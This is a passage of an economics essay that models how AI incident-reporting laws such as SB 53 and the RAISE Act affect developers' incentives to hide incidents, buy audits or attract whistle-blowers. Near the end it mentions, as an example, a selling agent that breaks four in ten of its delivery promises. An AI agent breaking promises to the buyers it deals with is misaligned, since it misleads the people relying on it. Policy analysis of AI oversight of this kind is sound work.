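If the expected penalty is 50, hiding an incident brings in 30 and reporting it brings in nothing, so the law has no effect. If the penalty is 90, customers have to value silence at exactly 90, because nobody would report if they valued it more and everybody would if they valued it less. The 80 developers without an incident each gain 10 compared with having no duty to report, although they haven't proved anything.

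This can save them money. Suppose a developer could prove its clean record with an audit that costs 15. Without the duty, a clean developer would buy the audit, because it would be left with 85 instead of the 80 it would get by staying silent. Once silence is worth 90, it doesn't need the audit. Marinovic and Varas describe the same effect, in which the risk of litigation reduces the disclosure of good news. They think a strict law can be a cheap way to inform the market when proof would expose valuable secrets, as developers say theirs would. But customers lose information in this example, because the audits would have identified every clean developer, and now one in ten silent developers has an incident to hide.

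Current laws may belong nearer the top of the table than the bottom. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. For a company that earns billions, a reputation for having no incidents could easily be worth more than that, so most of the penalty for hiding one would have to come from lawsuits and lost customers.

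California also keeps individual incident reports confidential, so a customer who hears nothing can't tell whether a developer had no incident or had one and reported it to the state. Only the state can treat the lack of a report as good news, and to share that news it would have to publish which developers had reported nothing.

Discovery depends heavily on people inside the company. Marinovic and Varas add to their model a whistle-blower who earns a reward for proving that a firm hid bad news, but has to spend money to investigate. If no firm hid anything, nobody would investigate, and hiding would be safe again. Some concealment therefore remains however large the penalty is. The whistle-blower in the model tends to investigate firms with poor past performance that have been quiet for a long time.

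The duty also covers only what the developer knows, which could tempt a developer to look less closely, as compulsory disclosure of test results could. If a developer reports no incidents, a buyer can infer only that none occurred. A selling agent that breaks four in ten of its delivery promises has probably never caused an incident that counts as critical under a safety law, so its developer's clean record shouldn't reassure a buyer who wants to see the logs.
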